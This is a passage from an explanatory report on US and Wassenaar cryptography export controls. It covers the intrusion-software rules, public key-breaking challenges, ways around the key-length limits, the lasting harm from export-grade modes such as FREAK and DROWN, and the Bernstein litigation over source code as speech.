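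The practical harm is probably small. Most products use a quantum-resistant algorithm only to agree on a key and then encrypt the data with a long symmetric key, so the older threshold already covers them. The addition matters mainly for components and development tools sold separately.

### Intrusion software: a definition without a number

In 2013 the members added a category that had no numerical threshold from the start. Reports had shown governments using commercial surveillance tools against their own citizens, and Ruohonen and Kimppa identify human rights as the main motive for the new controls. They also note that the members agreed to the controls without much public discussion.

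The members defined intrusion software by what it does. It must evade a computer's monitoring tools or defeat its protections, and it must also either extract or alter data or change a program's normal path so that it runs outside instructions. The members controlled the systems that create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and the technical knowledge for developing it, but not the software itself. They were targeting companies that sold governments the equipment to infect phones and manage them afterwards.

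Security researchers objected that this also described their ordinary work. A researcher usually writes a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that takes advantage of a flaw, to convince the software maker that the flaw is serious. A good exploit gets past the computer's protections and makes a program run outside instructions, which fits the definition, so an explanation of how to build one could count as controlled technology. Companies that test their clients' defences use tools that generate and deliver exploits automatically. The exemption for published information was of limited help, because researchers normally keep a flaw secret until the maker has fixed it, and they most need to send the details abroad before then.

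The controls' effect depended largely on how each government applied the text. The EU put them into its law at the end of 2014. The US Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015. It would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, with a presumption of refusal for tools that could exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker. The department received nearly 300 comments, many of them hostile, and did not put the proposal into force. That autumn Hewlett-Packard withdrew as sponsor of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers demonstrated new exploits for prizes, because the export rules were difficult to comply with.

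The United States renegotiated the text with the other members, and in December 2017 they agreed that the controls on technology would not apply to disclosing vulnerabilities or responding to cyber incidents. They also narrowed the control on tools that operate or communicate with intrusion software so that it covered only tools for "command and control", and they exempted software that only installs updates with the owner's permission.

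These changes narrowed the controls on intrusion software, as the notes had done for encryption, but they came sooner and for a different reason. The encryption threshold had separated products clearly when the members agreed it, and it became too broad as ordinary products adopted stronger encryption. The intrusion definition was too broad from the start, because attackers and defenders use the same techniques. It was also harder to apply, since a vendor can look up a key length in minutes but needs legal judgement to decide whether a testing tool is "specially designed" to deliver intrusion software. However, a definition by function does not go out of date merely because computers get faster. The members seem to have learned from the episode. When they later added tools that bypass a device's locks to copy its raw data, they excluded debuggers and tools that only remove a manufacturer's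 restrictions from a device (jailbreaking).

The United States adopted the intrusion controls in a rule issued in October 2021. The rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the members had agreed to the controls. It created a licence exception that lets companies send these tools to most destinations without applying first. The exception is narrower for governments in listed countries of concern, and it does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer system without its owner's permission.

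## How were the key-length limits evaded, and did they achieve anything?

After talking to senior American officials, the National Research Council concluded in 1996 that they wanted the limits to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad and did not expect to stop it permanently. The officials also wanted to watch and influence what companies were developing, and they could because vendors had to show them any product they hoped to export. Intelligence officials accepted that they would be able to read less foreign traffic in the long run, with or without controls. People found many ways around the limits, but a policy of delay can work despite considerable evasion if most people keep using ordinary products and those products stay weak.

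### Breaking exportable keys in public

In July 1995 Hal Finney, an American programmer, posted a record of an encrypted web session to a mailing list and challenged readers to decrypt it. The session used the 40-bit RC4 cipher in the export version of Netscape's browser and carried an order to Netscape's online shop under an invented name and address. Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French institute INRIA, found the key in August after running about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers for eight days. Another group had found it about two hours earlier.

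Netscape replied that decrypting one session took at least $10,000 worth of computing time. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology decrypted one in eight days on a single $83,000 graphics computer. The computer's maker estimated the cost at $584 a session.

A year later RSA Data Security, which sold encryption and wanted to show that customers needed longer keys, began offering prizes for breaking messages encrypted with keys of several lengths. Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys* collects the timings of most of the public searches.

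| Solved | Cipher | Equipment | Time | Keys tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40-bit RC4 (Netscape) | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days | Just over half |
| August 1995 | 40-bit RC4 (Netscape) | Machines of about 200 volunteers | 32 hours | 47% |
| January 1996 | 40-bit RC4 (Netscape) | One $83,000 graphics computer | 8 days | About half |
| January 1997 | 40-bit RSA challenge | About 250 idle university machines | 3.5 hours | About a third |
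| February 1997 | 48-bit RC5 | Several thousand computers | 13 days | 58% |
| June 1997 | 56-bit DES | Up to about 14,000 volunteers' machines a day | About 3 months | 52% |
| October 1997 | 56-bit RC5 | Tens of thousands of volunteers' machines | More than 8 months | 47% |
| February 1998 | 56-bit DES | Volunteers' machines | 39 days | 88% |
| July 1998 | 56-bit DES | One purpose-built machine, under $250,000 | 56 hours | 25% |
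| January 1999 | 56-bit DES | The same machine and nearly 100,000 PCs | 22 hours 15 minutes | 22% |

Most of these searches cost their organisers almost nothing, because they ran on otherwise idle computers. Goldberg (1997), in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?*, announced that he had solved the 40-bit challenge on the day RSA issued it, using spare machines at the University of California, Berkeley. The decrypted message read "This is why you should use a longer key." A student in Switzerland led the search for the 48-bit key, which took less than two weeks. The search tested 1.5 trillion keys an hour, according to RSA's announcement, which Farber (1997) circulated in *Swiss-based Ph.D. Student Solves 48-bit Key in RSA Data*.

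The 56-bit challenge used DES, the government's standard, so it mattered more. Curtin and Dolske (1998), in *A Brute Force Search of DES Keyspace*, describe how they and Rocke Verser organised the first public break. A central server gave each volunteer's computer a block of keys that would take about half an hour to test. The computer tested them when its owner was not using it, reported the result and requested another block. For most of the search the server was an outdated PC on a dial-up-speed connection, yet it coordinated around 10,000 machines. The organisers worried about the export rules, so they let only people in the United States and Canada download the search program.

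The drawback of a search of this kind for a spy or a thief is that tens of thousands of people know about it. The EFF removed that drawback in 1998 by building a machine from custom chips controlled by an ordinary PC. According to the EFF, officials had been claiming that governments could not decrypt DES messages, or that decrypting one would take months on multimillion-dollar networks of computers. The EFF built its machine in less than a year, and it found a key in 56 hours. Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, pointed out that anyone could use such a machine in secret.

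In January 1999 the EFF and distributed.net searched for a key using the machine and the PCs of volunteers around the world. The EFF (1999) reported that they were testing 245 billion keys a second when they found it. Both of the EFF's searches were lucky. At its average speed the machine alone would have needed nearly five days for a typical search, and the combined network about two. Even these times were short for a cipher that banks around the world relied on.

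Officials wanted exported products to use encryption weak enough for American agencies to break, and these products did, so the searches did not show that the limits had failed to achieve the government's aim. But the searches showed that students and hobbyists could break the encryption too, which made it hard to keep telling foreign customers that such products were secure.

### How long a key would have been enough?

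In January 1996, before most of the searches, Blaze, Diffie and five other specialists estimated how quickly attackers with different budgets could find a key using spare computer time, programmable chips that anyone could buy, or chips made for the purpose. The Business Software Alliance, a trade body whose members wanted freer exports, paid for the one-day meeting that led to their report.

| Attacker | Equipment | Average time, 40 bits | Average time, 56 bits | Key length needed in late 1995 |
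|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker | Spare computer time | 1 week | Infeasible | 45 bits |
| Hacker | $400 programmable chip | 5 hours | 38 years | 50 bits |
| Small business | $10,000 of programmable chips | 12 minutes | 556 days | 55 bits |
| Corporate department | $300,000 of custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours | 60 bits |
| Large company | $10 million of custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes | 70 bits |
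| Intelligence agency | $300 million of custom chips | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds | 75 bits |

"Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security" (1996) recommended at least 75 bits for data that needed protection at the time, and at least 90 for data that had to stay secret for 20 years. Finding a 40-bit key cost an attacker about eight cents with programmable chips and a tenth of a cent with custom ones.

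Blaze and colleagues underestimated some attacks and overestimated others. They thought a 56-bit key was out of reach for someone using spare computer time, but volunteers found one that way about 18 months later by pooling far more machines over the internet than one hacker could borrow. However, the EFF's machine was nearly 40 times slower than the estimate for a $300,000 budget, though the EFF had a little less money and also had to pay for the design. Clayton also thinks the figures for programmable chips were optimistic, but only by enough to change the required key length by a couple of bits.

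These errors hardly affect the recommendation. Overestimating an attacker's speed by a factor of 40 adds between five and six bits to the key length needed. Subtracting six bits from the recommended 90 would leave 84, more than twice the length that most vendors could freely export.

### Posting strong encryption online

The best-known evasion came before the 40-bit limit. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. In June 1991 someone posted it to Usenet, a worldwide system of online discussion groups. Anyone who read the group where it appeared could copy the program and pass it on. Later versions used a 128-bit cipher.

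Federal prosecutors in California investigated Zimmermann for three years. He consistently denied putting the program on the internet himself, as IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) records. In January 1996 the prosecutors told his lawyer, Philip Dubois, that they would not bring charges, and gave no reasons.

Dubois (1996), speaking for the defence and without inside knowledge, offered several guesses about why the government did not prosecute Zimmermann. Zimmermann might not have broken the law. The government might have feared a ruling that posting software on an American site was not an export, or that the export law was unconstitutional. It might also have wanted to avoid a public argument about whether citizens should have access to private communication. Dubois did not treat the decision as a victory on the law, and he warned that exporting cryptographic software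 was still illegal.

The prosecutor, William Keane, was equally cautious, telling the Wall Street Journal that people should not conclude "the Internet is now free for export" (reported in McCullagh, 1996, *Zimmermann case is dropped*). The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted* quoted Simson Garfinkel, author of a book about PGP, as saying that the government still had not clearly ruled on whether putting software online counted as exporting it.

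The little guidance that existed was odd. In a letter of March 1994, which the National Research Council examined, the State Department seemed to accept two ways of posting encryption software on an American computer. The owner could block visitors from outside the United States and Canada. Alternatively, the owner could put the software in a directory whose name changed every few minutes, and display the current name in a public file with a notice that the software was for American and Canadian use only. Someone in another country could get past this second barrier by reading the file and ignoring the notice. The letter did not bind the department, even in the case it addressed.

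The December 1996 rules settled part of the question by treating an online posting as an export unless the person posting took adequate precautions. By then PGP had been circulating for more than five years, and the government could not recall the copies already abroad. The investigation may still have deterred companies, since a company with lawyers and shareholders was less likely than a lone programmer to take a similar risk.

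### Exporting a program on paper

The 1996 export rules covered encryption source code on a disk but not the same code printed in a book. PGP Inc., the company Zimmermann had founded, used this exemption in 1997 to publish the source code of PGP 5.0. In a statement in the OpenBSD Handbook, the company cited the clause that exempted printed material and said it had published the code so that others could review it.

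The printed code filled 12 volumes and 6,000 pages. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reports that activists bought the books in the United States, took them to Norway and scanned them back into electronic form. Scanning software makes mistakes, and a single wrong character can stop a program from working. Antonomasia (1997), in *Text Formatting in Literary Works*, recounts that about 80 volunteers proofread the scanned text until it compiled into working software. The books came out in mid-June, and the job was finished by mid-August.

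The EFF likewise published the chip designs and software for its DES machine in a book, because publishing them online might have been a crime. COSIC, a Belgian research group, then began scanning the listings, according to its *EFF DES Cracker Source Code*. The paper exemption thus meant weeks or months of delay for foreign users and a lot of tedious work for volunteers, but foreign users could still get everything.

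### Writing it somewhere else

Encryption written abroad was outside the American rules from the start. Eric Young, an Australian programmer who had helped break Finney's challenge, was a main author of SSLeay, a free library for encrypting web connections. Developers outside the United States could build it into their products without the US government's permission.

American companies could also benefit from foreign work. The National Research Council described three routes that were apparently legal or hard to detect. An American company could sell a foreign partner the source code of a product without encryption, and the partner could add encryption and resell it. A foreign company could buy an American company that already owned strong encryption products, which the government generally did not try to recover. An American company could also cooperate with a legally independent foreign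 firm that used published cryptographic knowledge. In 1996, RSA Data Security announced that it would help fund Chinese government scientists to develop new encryption software.

Companies had to be careful when using these routes. A representative of a large American bank told the council that one US citizen working on the bank's encryption software in England might "taint" it, bringing it under American controls. Small companies often didn't have the lawyers or foreign partners they needed to try.

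### Repairing an export browser

The export browser was unusually easy to strengthen. In the version of the web encryption protocol that Finney's challenge used, a 40-bit connection ran a 128-bit cipher but revealed 88 bits of the key to anyone listening, so the browser already contained most of what it needed for strong encryption. Fortify, a free program available worldwide, altered installed copies of Netscape's export browser to offer the 128-bit mode to servers that supported it.

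Baltimore Technologies, based in London, sold a product called WebSecure that added 128-bit encryption without changing the browser, by sending its traffic through a separate program. Brokat, a German firm, did something similar for online banks, many of whose customers had an American browser limited to 40 bits. An advisory committee to the US government reported in 1998 that Brokat, founded four years earlier, had half of the European internet banking market, and that encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue. American controls had helped a foreign competitor enter a business much larger than encryption.

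But a patch helped only people who knew they needed one, found it and installed it. Brokat's approach was more effective because a bank could supply the extra program to all its customers, but the program protected them only when they used that bank's site.

### Leaving a socket

A vendor could also ship a product without strong encryption but with a cryptographic interface, or socket, for adding it. A foreign customer could then buy a strong encryption module locally and plug it in.

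The State Department and the NSA anticipated this and treated a product with such a socket as if it already contained encryption, even though the munitions rules did not mention sockets. According to the National Research Council, vendors generally understood and obeyed this unwritten practice, though they disliked it. One large vendor was reluctant even to keep the encryption in a separate internal part of its program, because a skilled person might find the connection and substitute another module. The practice therefore discouraged separating a program into parts, which is good engineering and had other uses.

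The policy had become slightly less rigid by 1996, when Microsoft received permission to ship Windows NT 4 with an approved socket. The version sold worldwide came with a 40-bit module. Many programs were also beginning to include general-purpose sockets for jobs such as compressing files or making backups, and the council thought it would be very hard to justify refusing them all a licence because someone might use the sockets for encryption.

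Officials blocked the socket more successfully than the other routes because it depended on large American vendors that needed their permission. Officials had no such control over foreign developers, volunteers with scanners or anonymous posters.

### Counting foreign products

Critics of the controls wanted to show that foreign customers already had good alternatives. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, began surveying encryption products in 1993 and had found 656 foreign ones by December 1997. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues at George Washington University updated that survey in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999). They counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, led by Britain (139) and Germany (104). At least 167 used a cipher they classed as strong, such as Triple DES or IDEA. They also identified 512 foreign companies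 that made or distributed such products, in at least 67 countries.

They collected the data by posting a request to online discussion groups and mailing lists, reading trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searching the web. Most of the new information came from search engines and company websites. Americans for Computer Privacy, the industry coalition lobbying against the controls, provided part of the funding.

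The count is good evidence that foreign products existed, but weaker evidence of how fast their number was growing. Some of the increase since 1997 came from better searching. Mexico's total rose from one to six because the team discovered five products from a single company, which had existed since 1996. The count also gives little indication of how many people used each product, since a niche disk-encryption tool counts the same as a leading firewall. Roughly a fifth of the products were confirmed to use strong ciphers, though many of the rest used 56-bit DES, which was still much stronger than 40-bit encryption.

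The quality of the foreign products is also uncertain. Hoffman and colleagues judged them to be as good as American ones on average. The National Research Council had examined brochures and manuals from the earlier survey and found serious faults. One British product accepted a single-character key, and an Israeli one had a master password known to the vendor. The council stressed that American products were not necessarily better, and cited a magazine reviewer with no training in cryptography who had opened protected files from four of eight popular American programs in under two hours. Trusted Information Systems had obtained working copies of fewer than 10 per cent of the products it listed, so nobody had tested most of them.

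The more important gap was in general-purpose software, where foreign makers offered little encryption. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their word processor, browser or operating system rather than buying it separately. A joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, released in January 1996, found no general-purpose software with encryption from foreign manufacturers. The government had an interest in that finding, but the National Research Council also concluded that very few foreign vendors offered such products. By 1999 foreign firms were strong in specialist security software. Check Point, an Israeli company, had 23 per cent of the firewall market on 1997 figures. Foreign makers of browsers and office software were much less of a threat to American ones.

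### Did the limits buy time?

The National Research Council found that the export controls had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of cryptography worldwide. American companies made more than half of the world's sales in information technology, the controls clearly limited their exports of encryption, and foreign vendors had not filled the gap. Free encryption programs from the internet were a poor substitute for most companies, which wanted a product that worked with their other software and a vendor to call when it failed.

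The limits also delayed the spread of strong encryption within the United States, as Netscape's browser shows. Netscape could legally sell 128-bit encryption to Americans, and the boxed version of its browser included it. But foreigners could reach the downloadable version, so Netscape limited that one to 40 bits. Downloading was so much more convenient that the weak version became far more common than the strong one, even in the United States. Similarly, domestic customers could replace the 40-bit module in Windows NT with a better one, but the council expected that many would not bother.

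The controls also weakened products that were supposed to be exempt. Kerberos, a system for proving who is using a computer, contained a small amount of code for encrypting messages. To avoid trouble, most sites that distributed Kerberos removed all of its cryptographic code, including the part that checked identities. Another company told the council that it had removed every cryptographic feature from a product for the same reason, although the rules treated authentication leniently.

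Some of the delay came from the licensing process. Foreign customers who expected a long wait did not approach American vendors. One American technology company asked to use its own strong encryption to communicate with its foreign offices. Officials told it that approval would be quick, but it was still waiting more than a year later.

The FBI told the council in 1995 that export controls might well have slowed the spread of encryption products and reduced the number sold in the United States. The council cited this to support its finding that the controls had weakened products at home.

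It is harder to say how much the controls slowed adoption. Few people used encryption in the United States either, where vendors could sell products of any strength, and many customers did not think about security. The council's best guess was that the controls and this lack of interest both contributed. The comparison with the United States is imperfect, because the controls also weakened products sold there. No one has produced a convincing estimate of the delay in years.

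The benefit to intelligence agencies is even harder to measure. Supporters of the controls pointed out that much of the traffic the government intercepted was unencrypted. That traffic would have been valuable, but the public evidence does not show which messages the agencies would have lost without the limits. The controls did not affect the major powers, which designed their own ciphers, and some foreign targets already used encryption that was unbreakable in practice. The gains probably came from smaller governments, companies and individuals who used whatever encryption came with their software.

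Officials also argued, according to the Congressional Research Service, that restraining strong encryption would give products with key recovery time to displace those without it. Customers never adopted key recovery widely enough for that to happen.

The limits were therefore better at slowing the spread of strong encryption than at preventing it. They worked because most people relied on a few large American suppliers that could not realistically defy the government, a condition that matters for any limit on something people can copy freely. They did little against anyone with a strong reason to evade them, which weakens the case officials made for the policy by citing terrorists and drug dealers.

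### Weak modes that outlived the rules

Some of the harm appeared only long after the limits ended. When a browser connects to a secure website, the browser and server first agree on which ciphers to use. In the 1990s, server operators who wanted foreign customers had to support the weak modes that exported browsers could handle, typically with 40-bit keys and 512-bit public keys. Software makers built these export modes into their products, and many of the modes remained after 2000. Browsers no longer chose them, so they seemed harmless.

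In March 2015 researchers at INRIA, Microsoft and other institutions disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a server altered the browser's opening message to request export-grade RSA, and the server replied with a 512-bit key. The browser should have rejected this key because it had requested a stronger one, but a bug made several common browsers accept it, including Apple's Safari and the browser supplied with many Android phones. The attacker then factored the 512-bit number, which took around seven hours and cost about $100 on rented computers. Many servers kept using the same weak key until they were restarted, so one factorisation could expose many connections.

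Scans at the time of disclosure found that 36.7 per cent of servers with browser-trusted certificates would still accept the export mode, as would 26.3 per cent of all servers offering secure web connections. The NSA's own public website was among the vulnerable sites. Developers had built OpenSSL, one of the faulty programs, from Young's Australian library. Young had worked outside American control, but a library that could not connect to American export browsers would have been much less useful, so the weak modes spread to foreign software.

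Logjam, which an overlapping group disclosed that May, did the same to Diffie-Hellman, another method of agreeing on a key. Here the flaw was in the protocol. The server signed its 512-bit numbers but not the choice of mode, so a browser could not detect that an attacker had requested the export version. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) found that 8.4 per cent of the secure sites among the million most popular domains were vulnerable. Most of the work in breaking such a connection depends only on a large prime number that servers can share, and 82 per cent of the vulnerable servers used the same one. After a week of preparation for that prime, the team could break a connection in about a minute.

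The DROWN attack of March 2016 could decrypt connections even when the browser was up to date and never used a weak mode. It exploited servers that still supported SSLv2, a web encryption protocol from 1995, alongside modern ones. The attacker recorded about 1,000 modern connections, then sent the server some 40,000 specially constructed SSLv2 messages based on them. Because SSLv2's export mode kept only 40 bits of each key secret, the attacker could find the keys used in the server's replies by trying every possibility, then use them to work out the secret protecting one of the recorded connections. In *DROWN*, Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues (2016) did this in under eight hours for $440 of rented computing.

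They found that 33 per cent of all secure web servers were vulnerable, as were 22 per cent of those with trusted certificates. Only about half of the vulnerable servers supported SSLv2 themselves. The others shared an RSA key with a machine that did, often an email server that its owner had forgotten to update.

All these figures measure exposure and do not show that criminals or governments used the attacks. An attacker generally had to be able to intercept the victim's traffic, and software makers fixed the main flaws quickly once they knew about them. Programmers and operators also contributed to the problem, since programmers introduced the FREAK bug and operators left obsolete modes switched on for 15 years. But without the export rules, nobody would have designed a 40-bit mode into these protocols, because stronger encryption required almost no extra resources. When the National Research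 Council assessed the harms of the controls in 1996, it counted lost sales and weaker products but could not have counted the servers that would still accept 512-bit keys in 2015.

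## What did the Bernstein litigation decide, and what did it leave open?

In 1995, while federal prosecutors were still deciding whether to charge Zimmermann over PGP, Daniel Bernstein sued the US government. Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish his encryption method, Snuffle, and discuss it with other researchers, but the State Department had told him it was a munition. He argued that requiring him to get a licence before publishing it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

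Bernstein won in the district court and then, narrowly, on appeal. The judges objected to officials' open-ended power over publication, but did not rule on whether the government could set a limit at a particular key length. The appeals court withdrew its opinion less than five months later, so the objection never became binding law.

### Four pages of source code

Bernstein meant Snuffle partly as a political argument. A hash function turns an input into an output of fixed size, and a one-way hash function cannot be reversed. The export rules controlled encryption but not hash functions. Bernstein thought this absurd, because many one-way hash functions were public and he believed that anyone could easily build an encryption system around one. Snuffle showed how to do so in less than four printed pages of source code. The code left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything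 until someone added one and compiled the result into object code.

In June 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether the munitions rules covered the source code for Snuffle, his encryption algorithm, and an academic paper explaining it. The department replied in August that Snuffle was on the munitions list, describing it as a "stand-alone cryptographic algorithm" that was not part of a finished product. It added that a commercial product containing Snuffle might fall outside its control. The 40-bit route the government opened that year also favoured finished products, so a software company had an easier way off the munitions list than a student like Bernstein.

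Bernstein could not tell whether the reply covered his paper, so in July 1993 he asked again, listing the paper, the two halves of the program and two explanations in English as separate items. The department ruled that all five were munitions. In June 1995, after he had sued, it wrote that it did not control the paper. In an April 1996 decision in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called it "disquieting" that officials had apparently treated an academic paper as a munition for nearly two years. According to the EFF, which supported the lawsuit, the rules also required Bernstein to register as an arms dealer.

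### The district court rulings

The government asked Patel to dismiss the case. It pointed out that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the State Department put on the munitions list, and argued that source code was conduct rather than speech. Patel accepted that she could not decide whether Snuffle belonged on the list, but held that she could decide whether the licensing system was constitutional.

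Patel also held that source code is speech, finding no meaningful difference between a programming language and German or French. The government had argued that an English description of a program only informs the reader, whereas source code lets someone encrypt data. Patel answered that recipes and do-it-yourself manuals are also useful, and that the First Amendment protects the music on a player-piano roll even though the roll directs an instrument rather than a musician. She suggested that even object code works as a language, but the case did not require her to decide that, and the appeals court later declined to take a position on it.

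In December 1996 Judge Patel ruled that the State Department's licensing of encryption software was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The system set no deadlines, provided no court review, and did not require the department to justify a refusal before a judge. But three weeks before the ruling, President Clinton had ordered that licensing of most encryption move to the Commerce Department, which issued its own rules three weeks after the ruling. Bernstein therefore had to challenge those rules as well.

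Patel struck down the Commerce rules too, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1997). The government's lawyers acknowledged that the issues had hardly changed. She thought the Commerce rules were in some ways worse for free speech, because they denied encryption software the exemptions that other software had for published material, research and teaching.

Patel was especially critical of the exemption for printed source code. The government's lawyers argued that turning a printed listing into a working program took considerable skill, and conceded that the rule therefore hindered only less skilled people. She replied that anyone who seriously threatened national security would probably make the effort. Volunteers had finished turning PGP's printed source code back into working software that same month.

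Bernstein argued that the emergency powers law, which Clinton had used to authorise the new rules, did not allow the government to control information. Patel disagreed, holding that the law's exemption for informational materials did not cover items already subject to export controls. She also wrote that the government could still regulate encryption in some ways even if source code was treated as speech.

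Her injunction protected only Bernstein and people who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program. She had considered a nationwide order but decided against issuing one before an appeal because she thought the questions were too new and important. Three days later she suspended her decision, as the Department of Justice's *Judge Stays Order in Encryption Case* (1997) announced. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that in September she suspended the injunction until the appeal was over. Exporters therefore still had to follow the rules she had declared unconstitutional.

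### How the appeal court reasoned

On 6 May 1999 a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, upheld Patel's ruling by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Fletcher, Bright and Nelson, 1999). Betty Fletcher wrote the main opinion, Myron Bright joined it with reservations, and Thomas Nelson dissented.

Fletcher first considered whether Bernstein could bring a facial challenge, which attacks the rules as a whole, without having applied for a licence. The Supreme Court had set out when people may bring such a challenge against a licensing system in *Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), a case about a mayor's power to decide who could put newspaper racks on public property. They may do so only if officials have enough discretion to favour some speakers or opinions over others and the licence is closely connected to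 expression.

The Commerce Department clearly had enough discretion, because it could refuse a licence whenever an export might be inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", and the rules did not define this further. Fletcher called this standard "little better than no constraint at all." The government promised that officials would not discriminate by content, but she held that this was irrelevant, because people who need a licence may censor themselves even if officials never abuse their power. She cited the National Research Council, which had heard from vendors that they had good reason not to complain because they were at the mercy of the export officials.

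It was harder to decide whether source code was expression, and Fletcher relied on how cryptographers use it. People write source code to be read, and a computer can run it only after someone has compiled it. Cryptographers can use it to describe a method more exactly than they could in English or general mathematical terms, and their colleagues can compile it to test whether the method is secure.

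One of Bernstein's witnesses, Harold Abelson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained this with square roots. Knowing the definition of a square root is not enough to find one. An ancient method is to guess the root, divide the original number by the guess, average the result with the guess, and repeat until the answer is close enough. Abelson said that computer science is concerned with writing down this "how to" knowledge precisely, and he gave the same method as a few lines of code. Fletcher concluded that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations. She had no doubt that courts would examine a licence requirement for publishing equations as a prior restraint, so they had to examine this one the same way.

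The government did not seriously dispute that cryptographers express ideas in source code. It argued that the rules were aimed instead at the code's ability to control a computer. Fletcher doubted that this described source code correctly, since source code must be compiled before a computer can run it. More importantly, she held that speech does not lose its protection because it also has a function. Otherwise, once computers could respond to spoken commands, the government could require a licence for speaking to them.

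The government also compared the rules to general laws such as building codes, which a city could misuse against a newspaper but which rarely affect what anyone publishes. Fletcher answered that the encryption rules explicitly applied to source code and regularly required scientists to submit their work to officials. Fletcher and the other judges all agreed that a licensing system can be a prior restraint whatever the government's purpose, so it did not matter that officials were not trying to suppress particular ideas.

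Fletcher then considered whether the rules had enough safeguards to be lawful. The Supreme Court had listed three in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. Officials must decide within a short, fixed time, courts must be able to review the decision promptly, and the censor must go to court and prove that the restriction is justified. The Commerce Department had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but the President had no deadline. An applicant could appeal within the department, but the department only had to answer "within a reasonable time", and the applicant could not challenge its answer in court. The rules therefore lacked the first two safeguards, so Fletcher did not need to decide whether the third applied.

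Courts may also allow a prior restraint when publication would directly and immediately endanger the nation, but the government did not claim that publishing Snuffle would do so.

### What the majority left undecided

Fletcher stressed that her ruling was narrow. She wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and she took no position on object code. Snuffle did not involve any, and nobody had given the court evidence that cryptographers use it to express ideas. The opinion therefore protected source code that programmers read, but it did not settle whether the same protection covered object code, the form in which companies sold most of their encryption, or other material made for machines, such as an AI model's weights.

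She also did not decide whether the rules were content-based, and so subject to the strictest constitutional test, or content-neutral and subject to an easier one. If the government had written a new licensing system with clear criteria, short deadlines and court review, her opinion would not have settled whether that system was lawful.

Fletcher thought that stopping the flow of scientific ideas, as distinct from controlling encryption products, struck at the heart of what the First Amendment protects. She added that restricting encryption might also affect the privacy of everyone who used electronic communications, but left that question for another case.

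The remedy was broader than the reasoning. The government asked the court to limit Patel's declaration to source code and leave the controls on object code and equipment in place. Fletcher accepted that the Commerce Department would probably have controlled those items anyway. But the regulations covered all three together, and separating them would have required line-by-line rewriting, which she considered the executive branch's job. If the decision had stood, the government would probably have had to redraft its encryption rules.

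### The case for treating code as a tool

Nelson thought the majority had misunderstood what encryption source code is mainly for. He compared it to the parts of a machine. Programmers write source code because writing object code directly would be extremely slow, and compiling source code takes only a few keystrokes. Academics such as Bernstein use it to explain ideas, but Nelson believed the overwhelming majority of people who receive it want to keep their messages secret.

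Nelson therefore regarded exporting source code as conduct that is only occasionally expressive. He cited an earlier Ninth Circuit decision about a Seattle ban on sitting or lying on certain pavements. The court had not let people challenge the whole ban just because sitting can be a form of protest. The encryption rules also applied to hardware, and they did not stop anyone from printing scholarly articles that contained source code. He took this to mean that the government was controlling a tool, not a subject of discussion.

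He thought Bernstein could still win, and would have sent the case back for Patel to decide whether applying the rules to Bernstein's own academic work was unconstitutional. The judges therefore disagreed mainly about whether one scientist's complaint justified striking down the rules for everyone.

Nelson was probably right that most people wanted encryption for its function, but most of them wanted a finished program, and someone who asks for the source code is more likely to be able to read it. Fletcher also noted that Bernstein had submitted extensive expert evidence on how cryptographers use source code, while the government had submitted none to rebut it, so Nelson's claim about the overwhelming majority was plausible but unsupported by the record.

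Bright, who was in the majority, agreed with Fletcher that source code lets programmers communicate, but he also saw merit in Nelson's view that the code's function does not deserve First Amendment protection. He suggested that the Supreme Court might review the case.

### Why the decision is not binding

The government asked for a rehearing by a larger group of the court's judges. The court agreed on 30 September 1999 and withdrew the panel's opinion in the same order, Hug (1999), *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*. A withdrawn opinion does not bind any court, although judges may still find its reasoning useful. Patel's rulings do not bind other judges either.

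The larger panel never decided the case. After the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, the court sent the case back to the original three judges to reconsider. The Congressional Research Service reports that in February the Commerce Department wrote to Bernstein that he could post his source code on his website, answering essentially the same question he had asked almost eight years earlier.

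Bernstein continued the case because the new rules still imposed some conditions. In 2002 he argued in *Plaintiff's Opposition to Defendants' Motion* that they remained an unconstitutional prior restraint. He now also had to deal with that year's Supreme Court decision in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District*. It held that a content-neutral permit system for events in public parks does not need all the *Freedman* safeguards, though it does need adequate standards and court review. This made it more important whether the encryption rules were content-neutral, a question Fletcher had left open. Patel dismissed the case in 2003 without answering that question, because the government was not threatening to enforce the rules against Bernstein.

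### Karn and Junger

Two other men brought similar cases, and the judges who heard them used different tests. Philip Karn, an engineer, wanted to export a cryptography book and a disk containing source code printed in the book. The State Department allowed the book but not the disk. In 1996 a federal district court in Washington, DC, rejected his challenge, according to the Congressional Research Service. The judge used a test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld a man's conviction for burning his draft card in protest. Under this test, the government may incidentally restrict speech if it is pursuing an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts no more speech than necessary.

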